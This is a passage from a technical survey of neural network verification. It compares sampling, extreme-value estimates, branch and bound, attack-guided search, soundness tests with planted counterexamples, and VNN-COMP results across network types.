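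With a fixed budget of a million samples, the average result was 4.70 out of a possible 5 for five coordinates and 10.08 out of 15 for fifteen. Sampled ranges are therefore reasonable for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but doubtful for the bias-field network. Sampling does far worse on images. With 784 equally weighted pixels, 350,000 samples typically reach 4.7 standard deviations from the mean, while the true extreme is 48.5 standard deviations away.

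An extreme-value correction should supply the rest, but it relies on a power law that holds only very close to the extreme. For a sum of d coordinates, a random input falls in that region with probability 1/d!, or about one in 3.6 million for ten coordinates. The estimate uses samples from the middle of the distribution, where values are nearly normally distributed. For the 784-pixel neuron, the true exponent a is 784, but PT-LiRPA's estimator typically returns about 3. With p = 0.01, the correction as printed adds 6 or 7 standard deviations on average, and the corrected range still covers less than a quarter of the true one. With the exponent −1/a, an interval that should miss 1% of the time would miss about half the time.

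*Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) reports the same difficulty for random search in general. In large dimensions, the search converges much more slowly than the classical estimates predict, because those estimates describe the limit of very many samples.

Marzari and colleagues checked convergence on the bias-field network by comparing smaller samples with their sample of 350,000. From about 300,000 samples on, the ranges differed by less than 0.001 on average. The ranges were therefore growing slowly, but they could still be far from complete. For the 784-pixel neuron, increasing the sample from 300,000 to 350,000 would lengthen the range by less than 1%, although about 90% of the true range would still be missing.

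No correction can detect a minimum that no sample has come near. Polyak and Shcherbakov construct a function on a 15-dimensional ball with a local minimum of −0.5 and a global minimum of −1. A random point has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ of falling in the zone that leads to the global minimum. Estimates based on the ordered sample values therefore settle near −0.5, and nothing in the samples indicates an error.

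### Estimating very small failure probabilities

There are better methods than plain sampling for estimating how often a random input fails. Plain sampling needs about 300,000 runs to estimate the small network's unsafe share of one in 3,000 with a relative standard error of 10%, and it is infeasible for a share of 10⁻²⁰.

Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar used multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Let s(x) be the negative of the margin, so that an input is unsafe when s(x) ≥ 0, and choose levels −∞ = L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K = 0. Then

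P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The algorithm draws uniform samples and sets the first level low enough for many of them to exceed it. It keeps these samples, moves them randomly while keeping them above the level, and uses them to estimate the next factor. If each factor is about one tenth, a probability of 10⁻²⁰ takes 20 levels, so the work grows with the size of the exponent (20) rather than with the inverse of the probability (10²⁰).

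Samples that reach the last level are counterexamples, but a run that never reaches it doesn't prove robustness, because the samples may all have gathered around a local minimum of the margin. This would happen in Polyak and Shcherbakov's example, where each level leads further from the global minimum.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) covers random forests as well and uses a different technique, importance sampling, which draws failures more often than they would otherwise occur and weights the results to correct for this. Marzari and colleagues also mention a 2022 method that estimates how often a model fails when the attack is drawn at random from a given distribution. All these methods measure failures on random inputs, not on inputs an attacker chooses.

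### CLEVER and gradient masking

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced extreme value theory to the field with a robustness score called CLEVER. If the absolute values of the entries in the margin's gradient sum to at most G everywhere in the region, then changing each coordinate by at most d lowers the margin by at most Gd. The network is therefore robust up to radius m(x₀)/G, as long as this radius stays inside the region. CLEVER estimates G by sampling gradients, fitting an extreme-value distribution to the largest ones and taking the upper end of that distribution. The paper presents the score as independent of any particular attack.

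For the small network at ε = 0.35, the margin at the centre is 6. The absolute gradient entries add up to 7 on most of the region, but to 41 on 9.6% of it. With G = 41 the radius is 6/41 ≈ 0.146, a valid though cautious lower bound on the true radius of 0.341. If every sample missed the steep part, G would be 7 and the score would be 0.35, which is the most that a region of this size allows and slightly more than the true radius. Ten samples miss the steep part about 36% of the time, and a hundred almost never do. In high dimension, the steep part can be far too small for random samples to find.

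Ian Goodfellow raised a different objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). A staircase function, which rounds its input to fixed steps, has slope zero except at the jumps, and random samples practically never land on a jump. If the network applies such a function with very fine steps, its answers hardly change, but every sampled gradient is zero and the network gets a high robustness score. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER has the same weakness as tests that use gradient attacks and gives no true lower bound.

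Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who designed CLEVER, addressed hidden gradients in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) by using a smooth approximation in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues had done for attacks. They demonstrated the method on a 121-layer ImageNet network and also derived a second-order score for twice-differentiable classifiers. The approximation works when the evaluator knows which operation hides the gradient, but it doesn't turn a sampled maximum into a bound. PT-LiRPA samples neuron values instead of gradients, so a fine staircase function would hardly affect its ranges, but it still has to extrapolate from samples that lie far from the extremes.

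## How do verifiers combine the search for counterexamples with proof?

Most leading verifiers first try a quick attack. If it fails, they use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds the margin on each part until it proves every part safe or finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attack comes first because the proof takes much more computation.

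Every input the verifier tries gives an upper bound on the smallest margin in the perturbation region, and every relaxation gives a lower bound.

### Branch and bound step by step

A typical search works as follows:

1. Attack the whole region and record the lowest margin found. Stop if it is zero or below.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin by linear relaxation. Stop if it is positive.
3. Run the network on the input where the relaxation is lowest. Stop if this is a counterexample.
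4. Split the problem in two, either by halving the range of one input or by fixing the sign of one ReLU's pre-activation value.
5. Bound each part. Drop the parts with positive lower bounds and keep the others for further splitting.
6. Repeat until no parts are left, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

The true minimum margin lies between the lowest of the parts' lower bounds and the lowest margin found so far. Splitting raises the lower bound, and trying more inputs can reduce the lowest margin found. The verifier can stop before the two meet, as soon as both are on the same side of zero. If it splits on ReLUs, the search always ends, because the network is linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed. However, the number of parts can grow exponentially.

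The small network from the first section needs only one split at ε = 0.3:

| Step | Lower bound | Lowest margin found |
|---|---|---|
| One signed gradient step from the centre, to (−0.3, 0.7) | none | 3.9 |
| Linear relaxation of the whole region | −1.9 | 3.9 |
| Run at the relaxation's lowest point, (0.3, 0.7) | −1.9 | 1.7 |
| Split on the sign of q₁ | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Both neurons of the first layer are active throughout this region, so q₁ is the only undecided one. Where q₁ is negative, the margin is x₁ + 6x₂, which is at least 3.9. Where q₁ is positive, the margin is −27x₁ + 14x₂, which is at least 1.7. Both parts are safe, and the lower and upper bounds meet at the true minimum.

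### Where the attacks run

A verifier can use the relaxation to find a better test point than a gradient attack does. At ε = 0.35 the small network has counterexamples in one corner, and PGD reaches them from only about 9.6% of starting points. The linear relaxation of this region gives a lower bound of about −4.4 on the margin, which does not settle whether the network is robust. But the relaxation is lowest at (0.35, 0.65), and running the network there gives a margin of −0.35, which refutes robustness with a single forward pass. On larger networks the point found this way is often not a real counterexample, so the verifier has to run the network on it.

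A verifier can also run an attack on every part of the input region. Charon, which Greg Anderson, Shankara Pailoor, Işıl Dillig and Swarat Chaudhuri presented in 2019, searches a box of inputs for a counterexample by gradient steps, tries to prove the box safe with an over-approximation, and splits it in two if neither succeeds. A policy learned from earlier problems chooses the type of over-approximation and where to split, partly based on the point that the attack reached. Charon accepts an input as a counterexample if its classification margin is at most a small δ. This guarantees that the procedure ends, but a reported counterexample may still be classified correctly, by a margin of at most δ.

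Attacking a part is straightforward when the parts are boxes, because PGD can clip its steps to the box. A part defined by the signs of ReLUs can have bent sides, which makes it harder to keep the attack inside. But the attack doesn't have to stay inside the part, because a counterexample anywhere in the perturbation region disproves robustness.

### Which part to examine first

The order in which the verifier checks the parts matters only if the network is not robust. The tree below uses invented numbers. "Lower" is the lower bound from the relaxation, and "found" is the lowest margin among the inputs tried in that part.

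```
Whole region                lower -2.0   found  0.9
|-- A: neuron 1 inactive    lower -0.4   found  1.1
|   |-- A1: neuron 2 inactive   lower  0.3   safe
|   `-- A2: neuron 2 active     lower  0.2   safe
`-- B: neuron 1 active      lower -1.5   found  0.9
    |-- B1: neuron 3 inactive   lower  0.1   safe
    `-- B2: neuron 3 active     lower -0.6   found -0.2
```

A verifier that takes the parts in the order it created them has to examine all seven to find the counterexample in B2. If it splits B before A, because B has the lower bound, it finds the counterexample without examining A1 or A2. If B2 had been safe, the verifier would have had to examine all seven parts in either order.

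Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, built the tool Oliva on this idea. It gives each undecided part the score

λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · L / L_min,

where depth is the number of splits that led to the part, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, L is the part's lower bound and L_min is the lowest such bound. Depth counts because the relaxation is more accurate after more splits, so a negative bound there is less likely to be a false alarm. With λ = 0.5, and ignoring depth, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.375.

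One version of Oliva always follows the branch with the highest score. The other borrows from simulated annealing and picks branches at random, often at first and less often as the search continues. Runs with different random seeds explore the tree differently, so repeated runs can succeed where a fixed rule gets stuck.

The test used 690 problems on five networks, two trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The baseline used the same relaxation and rule for choosing neurons as Oliva, but took the parts in the order they were created. It settled 276 problems, and the greedy version of Oliva settled 539. The reported speed-up over this baseline was up to 80 times, with a median of 2.2, but on the least favourable problem Oliva took about 50 times as long. For networks that turned out to be robust, the two were about equally fast.

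It is less clear that the score identifies the parts most likely to contain counterexamples. On 25 problems from one CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1, and the average speed-up stayed between 3.4× and 4.7×. At λ = 1, the lower bound is used only to remove parts already proved safe, and the search is depth-first. Much of the gain may come from searching depth-first alone. At λ = 0.5, the depth term hardly matters, since 20 splits in a network of 6,244 ReLUs add only 0.0016 to the score.

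Eager falsification, a method that Xingwu Guo and others published in 2021, checks each wrong class separately and starts with those that have the highest "affinity" to the correct class, to find counterexamples sooner. An image from a ten-class dataset has nine wrong classes. If only one of them has a counterexample, a verifier that checks them in random order completes four unnecessary proofs on average before reaching it. If the network is robust, the verifier needs all nine proofs in any order.

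BaB-Attack (2022), by Huan Zhang, Shiqi Wang and others, uses branch and bound to search for counterexamples, without trying to prove robustness. It searches over the states of the ReLUs and keeps only the most promising branches at each level. It also uses fast attacks to collect inputs that almost fool the network, fixes many of the ReLUs in the states these inputs suggest, and searches over the rest. It found counterexamples that attacks on the input had missed.

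### Narrowing an exact search with an attack

If PGD finds a counterexample at distance d, an exact solver looking for the nearest one can ignore all inputs farther away than d. More neurons keep the same sign throughout this smaller region, so the solver has fewer cases to consider.

In the small network at ε = 2, three ReLUs are undecided. The counterexample from the second section is at distance 0.385. Within that distance, p₂ is always positive, so only two ReLUs are undecided.

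*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents Agrify, a tool that uses this method. Agrify computes each neuron's range on the narrowed region and then builds a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. The solver then looks for the nearest counterexample.

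Agrify was compared with three complete verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 15 of its 255 levels. The table gives total times. "Robust" and "not robust" are Agrify's answers on images that the network classified correctly.

| ReLUs | Robust | Not robust | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3 | 96 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s |
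| 60 | 12 | 87 | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s |
| 1,024 | 15 | 83 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s |
| 500, trained for robustness | 94 | 4 | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s |

The third competitor, Neurify, finished only on the smallest network, which took 799 seconds. Zhu and colleagues claim a speed-up of as much as 69 times, but the largest ratio between completed times is about 36. Venus was four to eight times as fast as Agrify on the first three networks, though it had an easier task because it doesn't look for the nearest counterexample.

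Agrify's largest gain is on the fourth network, and narrowing the search region can't explain it. Nearly all the images there are robust at the tested radius, so any counterexample that PGD finds for them lies outside the region and can't narrow it. A more likely reason is that Agrify's method for computing neuron ranges takes less work. Another possible reason is that, by default, it checks only the class with the second-highest score. Its published counts agree with MIPVerify's on all four networks, but a proof of robustness must rule out every wrong class, so a user who needs one should repeat the query for each.

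On the first three networks, most images are not robust. If PGD finds a counterexample within the permitted region, it has already disproved robustness, and the solver then only improves the estimate of the distance.

### Skipping levels of the tree

Branch and bound also wastes time computing bounds for parts that clearly need more splitting before they can be verified. If a part needs ten splits before its lower bound becomes positive, an ordinary verifier computes ten bounds, but only the last one contributes to the proof.

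Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, proposed splitting several ReLUs at once. They call the level at which a path through the tree first becomes provable its verdict boundary. Lower bounds usually rise along a path, so finding this level resembles looking up a value in a sorted list. One version of their tool, BMiner, tries levels at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until a proof succeeds, then searches between the last failure and the first success. The other version extrapolates from how fast the bound has risen. If the bound is −2.0 at the start and −1.2 after four splits, it has risen by 0.2 per split, so BMiner next tries level 10, where the bound would reach 0 at that rate.

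After finding the boundary, BMiner still has to examine every branch that the path passed. If the path has three splits, for example, these branches are the one where the first sign is reversed, the one where the first is kept and the second reversed, and the one where the first two are kept and the third reversed. Together with the proved part, they cover the whole region, so the proof is sound even if a bound falls after a split. This can happen in α,β-CROWN, which optimises its relaxation anew for each part, but it is fairly rare in practice. The bound never fell along 97% to 99% of paths in four of the five test networks, and along 72% in the fifth.

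In 500 tests, the extrapolating version reduced the average running time of α,β-CROWN by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. The largest reduction was 44.7%, and in the worst case BMiner took 16.7% longer because it had jumped too far and had to go back. The doubling version reduced running time by only about 4%. The gains come from long paths. In one problem, the extrapolating version examined an average of 6.3 parts for paths of 16 to 40 splits, compared with 11.2 for the doubling version.

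Some of these techniques are already used in competition tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, combines eager falsification, Oliva's search and verdict boundaries. ACT came tenth of 13 in 2026, and α,β-CROWN came first. The ranking is weak evidence about the techniques, because ACT entered only 14 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN entered all of them.

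### How much time to spend on each

A verifier has to divide its time between searching for counterexamples and proving parts of the input region safe, before anyone knows whether the network is robust. If the network is robust, the search can't contribute to a proof. Otherwise, time spent proving parts safe is wasted unless it leads the search to a counterexample.

Suppose an attack takes a seconds and refutes a share s of the non-robust instances, each of which would otherwise cost P seconds of fruitless proof. If a share v of all instances is non-robust, attacking first saves time on average when

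v · s · P > a.

Suppose, for illustration, that the attack lasts one second and succeeds on 90% of non-robust instances, and that P is 1,000 seconds. The attack then saves time on average if more than about one instance in 900 is non-robust. If extending the attack to 100 seconds raises its success rate to 92%, the extra 99 seconds save at most 20 seconds per instance, so they are never worthwhile. This would explain why verifiers attack briefly and then move on.

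The BMiner experiments show how differently tools perform on the two kinds of instance. The totals below cover all five networks, 100 problems each:

| Tool | Proved robust | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| BMiner, doubling | 366 | 8 | 126 |
| BMiner, extrapolating | 373 | 12 | 115 |

Ren and colleagues attribute Oliva's refutations to its focus on finding counterexamples quickly. Oliva completes 80 fewer proofs than α,β-CROWN, more likely because the two tools use different relaxations than because of this focus. Reordering the parts takes almost no time and doesn't change how many need a proof.

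In the Oliva paper, the ranking is reversed. On the same five network architectures, Oliva settled 539 of 690 problems and α,β-CROWN settled 307. The mix of problems may explain the difference. Changing the search order hardly helps on robust instances, so most of the 263 problems by which Oliva beat its own baseline were probably non-robust. That would be over a third of the set, whereas Oliva refuted only 9% of the problems in the later experiment. Both experiments also ran on eight-core processors, whereas α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors, so neither measures its best performance.

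An instance can't be both robust and non-robust, so Oliva's 44 refutations and the extrapolating BMiner's 373 proofs are for different instances. Running both tools would settle at least 417 of the 500 instances, compared with 385 for the better tool alone. A user with two machines might therefore settle more instances by running one tool for proofs and another for counterexamples than by looking for the best way to divide a single tool's time between them.

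### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

If an attack finds no counterexample and a verifier reports a proof, users usually have no independent way to check the answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers built on the architecture of language models). No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

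Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to have known counterexamples that attacks would miss. For each chosen image, they picked a random changed image near a corner of the perturbation region. They trained the network to misclassify this changed image by a small margin and to resist PGD everywhere else. These two aims conflict. Each new round of training against PGD also tended to undo earlier ones, so they reused the attacks from the last 300 rounds.

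They then tried to find the planted counterexamples with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. They kept the 206 counterexamples, in 26 networks, that neither attack found. The networks are small, with 10 to 75 inputs and two classes. They include fully connected and convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. In the two networks the researchers examined more closely, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified input, while ε was 0.2 or 0.5.

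Three of the four verifiers tested claimed false proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
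| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of values with its mean. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute bounds with the same library, which handled only patches that don't overlap. When patches did overlap, it gave wrong bounds without a warning, so agreement between the two tools was weak evidence. The library's developers have since corrected the fault. Marabou's developers suspect that its error comes from its connection to a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown. Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou supports vision transformers, so the test covered less of their code.

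Branch and bound found a few of the hidden counterexamples that the attacks had missed. Judging from the figures for the sigmoid networks, α,β-CROWN refuted 4 of 11 instances when it split on inputs and none when it split on neurons. In most other cases the verifiers neither found the counterexample nor reported a proof.

The annual competition has adopted a version of this test. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every instance in this version has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a fault. Under the 2026 rules, a wrong answer, such as a false proof, loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10.

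Ordinary samples can expose some faults in a verifier without a planted counterexample. ACT compares the values that neurons take on sampled inputs with the bounds computed for those neurons. In the small network at ε = 2, the input (2, 1.5) gives q₁ = 22, so an upper bound of 20 on q₁ would be wrong, whatever the verifier concluded about robustness. On an image classifier, this check could miss a fault that shifts the bounds only slightly, because random samples stay far from the ends of most neurons' ranges.

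## How do accuracy and cost change with the type and size of the network?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Difficulty depends more on how many inputs can change, how many neurons stay undecided and which operations the network performs. In the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of two transformers with about 70,000 parameters each.

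The VNN-COMP competition is the best basis for comparing tools because the organisers run every tool themselves, on the same problems and on machines of equal cost.

### Rules and scoring

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total at most six hours, although two of the 2026 benchmarks exceed this. Each team chooses one of three rented machines, two of which have a graphics processor.

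A correct proof and a valid counterexample each earn 10 points, an undecided instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points, and add up the scores. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. A tool with a negative total on a benchmark gets zero for it. Finishing well within the time limit earns no extra points.

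The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, so a tool normally loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Even if the organisers caught every false proof, a tool would gain points on average by claiming "robust" as long as more than 15 in 16 of those claims were right.

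*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won both years. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in 2026. The figures below come from the 2026 regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for.

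### How many instances were refuted, proved and unsolved

The table gives the α,β-CROWN results that Ladner and colleagues report. The last column shows how many counterexamples SuperSimple found. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit | Refuted | Proved | Unsolved | Refuted by SuperSimple |
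|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected, ReLU | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 47 | 139 | 0 | 38 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | Fully connected, ReLU | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 662 | 418 | 0 | 662 |
| Distribution shift | Fully connected, ReLU and sigmoid | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 300 s | 8 | 64 | 0 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 33 | 127 | 40 | 33 |
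| TinyImageNet | Convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 38 | 139 | 23 | 35 |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 0 | 18 | 0 | no result |
| Vision transformers | Attention | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 0 | 123 | 77 | no result |
| Traffic signs | Binarised convolutional | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 36 | 0 | 9 | no result |

Finding a counterexample usually takes much less time than proving a property. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN typically refuted a property in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and proved one in about two seconds. On CIFAR-100, it took about one second to refute robustness and mostly 17 to 30 seconds to prove it, while Vibecheck took about two seconds to refute it and mostly 15 to 35 seconds to prove it.

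α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track and refuted 1,182 (37% of those settled). More than half of the refutations came from safeNLP. Without that benchmark, that share falls to 25%.

These shares depend heavily on the choice of instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN could prove robust. The transformer instances also exclude images for which PGD found a counterexample, which is why no tool refuted any of them.

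### How many counterexamples simple attacks find

SuperSimple refuted 1,007 instances, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. It returned no answers on six benchmarks where α,β-CROWN refuted 95 instances. On the remaining benchmarks, SuperSimple refuted 93% as many instances as α,β-CROWN.

The difference there is 80 instances, and 61 of them belong to two artificial benchmarks for testing verifiers. One is the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples hidden from PGD. SuperSimple found none of these, but α,β-CROWN found 45. Another six of the 80 are in a power-grid benchmark whose designers adjusted the problems until a simple PGD attack failed. So on ordinary benchmarks, a basic attack finds nearly all the counterexamples that any tool finds. Some of the unsolved instances may have counterexamples that no tool has found.

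Simple proof methods prove far fewer instances. SuperSimple proved 544, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of this gap arises because several benchmarks leave out instances that a simple relaxation can prove.

### Claiming safety from samples

SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, uses an under-approximation even to claim that a network is safe. It runs the network on evenly spread inputs, improves the most promising ones by optimisation and records the range of outputs it finds. If this range contains no violation, SobolBox reports that the property holds. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound.

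In 2026 the organisers accepted 204 of these answers. All but one were for networks with at most five inputs, where sampling can come close to the extremes. SobolBox also gave two wrong answers, both on a benchmark of image generators with five inputs. These were almost certainly false claims of safety, since other tools found two more counterexamples there than SobolBox. On the same benchmark, SobolBox earned 10 points for an instance that no other tool had proved or refuted.

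SobolBox was also slow. On ACAS Xu, it took about 66 seconds to report that a property held, while α,β-CROWN could prove it in about two seconds. The tools ran on different machines, but the machines cost the same.

### Size and undecided neurons

A large network can be easy to verify if few of its inputs change. One benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Five tools settled all 32 of its instances. The VGG16 results also need some caution, because some of the properties allow only one pixel to change.

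The ReluSplitter benchmark shows why parameter counts can mislead. It rewrites a network so that the function stays the same but more neurons become undecided. For example, suppose a neuron's value y always lies between 1 and 3. One can replace it with

2 + max(0, y − 2) − max(0, 2 − y),

which equals y but contains two undecided ReLUs. With slope 0.5 for the lower line, a linear relaxation now shows only that the new expression is at least y − 0.5. PGD is largely unaffected, because the outputs and almost all the gradients are the same. SuperSimple found all 24 known counterexamples in this benchmark but proved only 28 of the 96 properties that hold. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances by splitting.

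A more direct test of size comes from six convolutional image classifiers with seven layers, trained to make proofs easier. Their designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and ε | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

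Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in the first row but did not change them in the second. Training for a larger radius probably leaves fewer neurons undecided, but it also lowers accuracy on unchanged images, from 84% to 57% at the standard width.

Timeouts also make it hard to compare the networks' robustness. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.04% of images on the standard network and 60.28% on the wider one. Any of the unsolved images could be robust, so the true share lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

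### ReLU and S-shaped activations

ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so enough splits always lead to an exact answer. However, their flat regions can stop a gradient attack. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, and 50 of these networks have a counterexample. SuperSimple found a counterexample for 34 of the 50. Four tools that use branch and bound settled all 100.

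Splitting is expensive, so it helps to tighten the bounds first. In the small network at ε = 2, the separate ranges of b₁ (at most 22) and b₂ (at least 0) gave only f = −2b₁ + b₂ ≥ −44. But b₁ = max(0, 4a₁ − 2a₂) and b₂ = 2a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are never negative, so b₁ ≤ 2b₂. Hence

f ≥ −2b₁ + b₁/2 = −1.5b₁ ≥ −33,

which is the true minimum.

An inequality such as b₁ ≤ 2b₂ is called a multi-neuron bound. Computing such bounds for every neuron is slow, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a few neurons. They choose these neurons with the rules verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split, since those rules identify neurons with loose relaxations. On fully connected MNIST networks, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than the original and took 17% less time. They compared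 it only with other methods inside Marabou, so the gain may not carry over to faster verifiers.

S-shaped activations have smooth gradients that can become very small but are rarely exactly zero. However, no finite number of splits makes such a network linear. On an interval of length w, a chord differs from the sigmoid by at most about 0.012w². Halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter, but never to zero. A verifier can still finish if the margin is larger than the remaining error.

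Six of the leading tools settled all 72 instances of the distribution-shift benchmark, which combines ReLUs and sigmoids. In this benchmark, the 784 pixels of the original image stay fixed, and only the few numbers that describe a distortion change. The results therefore don't show how well these tools would perform if every pixel could change.

### Convolutional networks

On convolutional networks, DualApp's gradient version was slower than sampling because it computes a separate gradient for every neuron. The problem grows with image size. The second layer of VGG16 has 3.2 million neurons, so finding their under-estimated domains by gradient steps would take 3.2 million backward passes, while sampling needs only 1,000 forward passes for the whole network. But those samples would cover only a small part of most neurons' ranges in the deeper layers.

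An attack on the margin avoids this problem because it needs only one gradient per step. SuperSimple found all 33 known counterexamples on the CIFAR-100 networks and 35 of 39 on TinyImageNet. Vibecheck found one more counterexample on TinyImageNet than α,β-CROWN did.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its state back in, so bounding errors can build up at each step. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and each step rotates them by 45 degrees. Interval bounds then grow by a factor of √2 per step, and by a factor of 32 after ten steps, although the true ranges never grow by more than a factor of √2 in total. Substituting linear bounds back to the inputs avoids this particular error.

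It does not remove the error from multiplication. The most common recurrent design, long short-term memory (LSTM), updates its memory cₜ and its state hₜ as follows:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ,

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ).

The gates fₜ, iₜ and oₜ are sigmoids that control how much to forget, add and pass on, and gₜ is the new information. Both factors in each product depend on the input.

Linear bounds on a product of two variables are planes instead of lines. If the two variables range over intervals of length a and b, the best planes above and below their product are ab/2 apart at the centre. Doubling both lengths therefore quadruples the gap, and the wider bounds pass to the next time step.

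Prover, a 2021 tool, fits each plane to sampled points and then shifts it if it crosses the surface. Like DualApp, it uses samples only to choose a bound, not to prove that the bound holds. DeepPrism, the tool in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, chooses both planes together, using one linear program instead of two. It minimises a weighted sum of the volume between the planes and a measure of how steeply they tilt. The volume depends only on the distance between the planes at the centre. The best weight on volume in the paper's experiments was 0.674.

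The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier tools on image, speech and text tasks. It also cites RNN-Guard, a 2023 method, as twice as precise as ordinary zonotopes. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a recurrent network, so these claims can't be compared with competition results.

### Transformers

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, also multiplies variables. It compares parts of the input by multiplying two sets of numbers that depend on the input, turns the results into weights, and multiplies the weights by a third set of such numbers. The gap between the planes appears in both multiplications.

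The competition's two vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and accuracies of about 60% on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's designers replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. This is surprising because it proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. The result may be right, but the rules were unlikely to reveal an error, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which PGD found counterexamples. Marabou also reported proofs for every transformer instance in 2023, and those proofs turned out to be unsound. The 77 instances that α,β-CROWN left open are therefore best treated as unsettled.

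### Binarised and quantised networks

A binarised network restricts its weights, its activations or both to +1 and −1. A binarised activation is a step function whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. A gradient attack therefore needs a smooth substitute for this function in the backward pass, as with other kinds of gradient masking.

Results on such networks can vary widely between tools. Of the 45 instances in the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN refuted 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. No tool proved any instance robust. The perturbations ranged from 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel, so some of the nine unsolved instances may be robust.

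Quantised networks store numbers at low precision, such as eight-bit integers, and rounding creates many small steps instead of one large one. Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmark that covers these networks, so there are no competition figures for them.

### Method families compared

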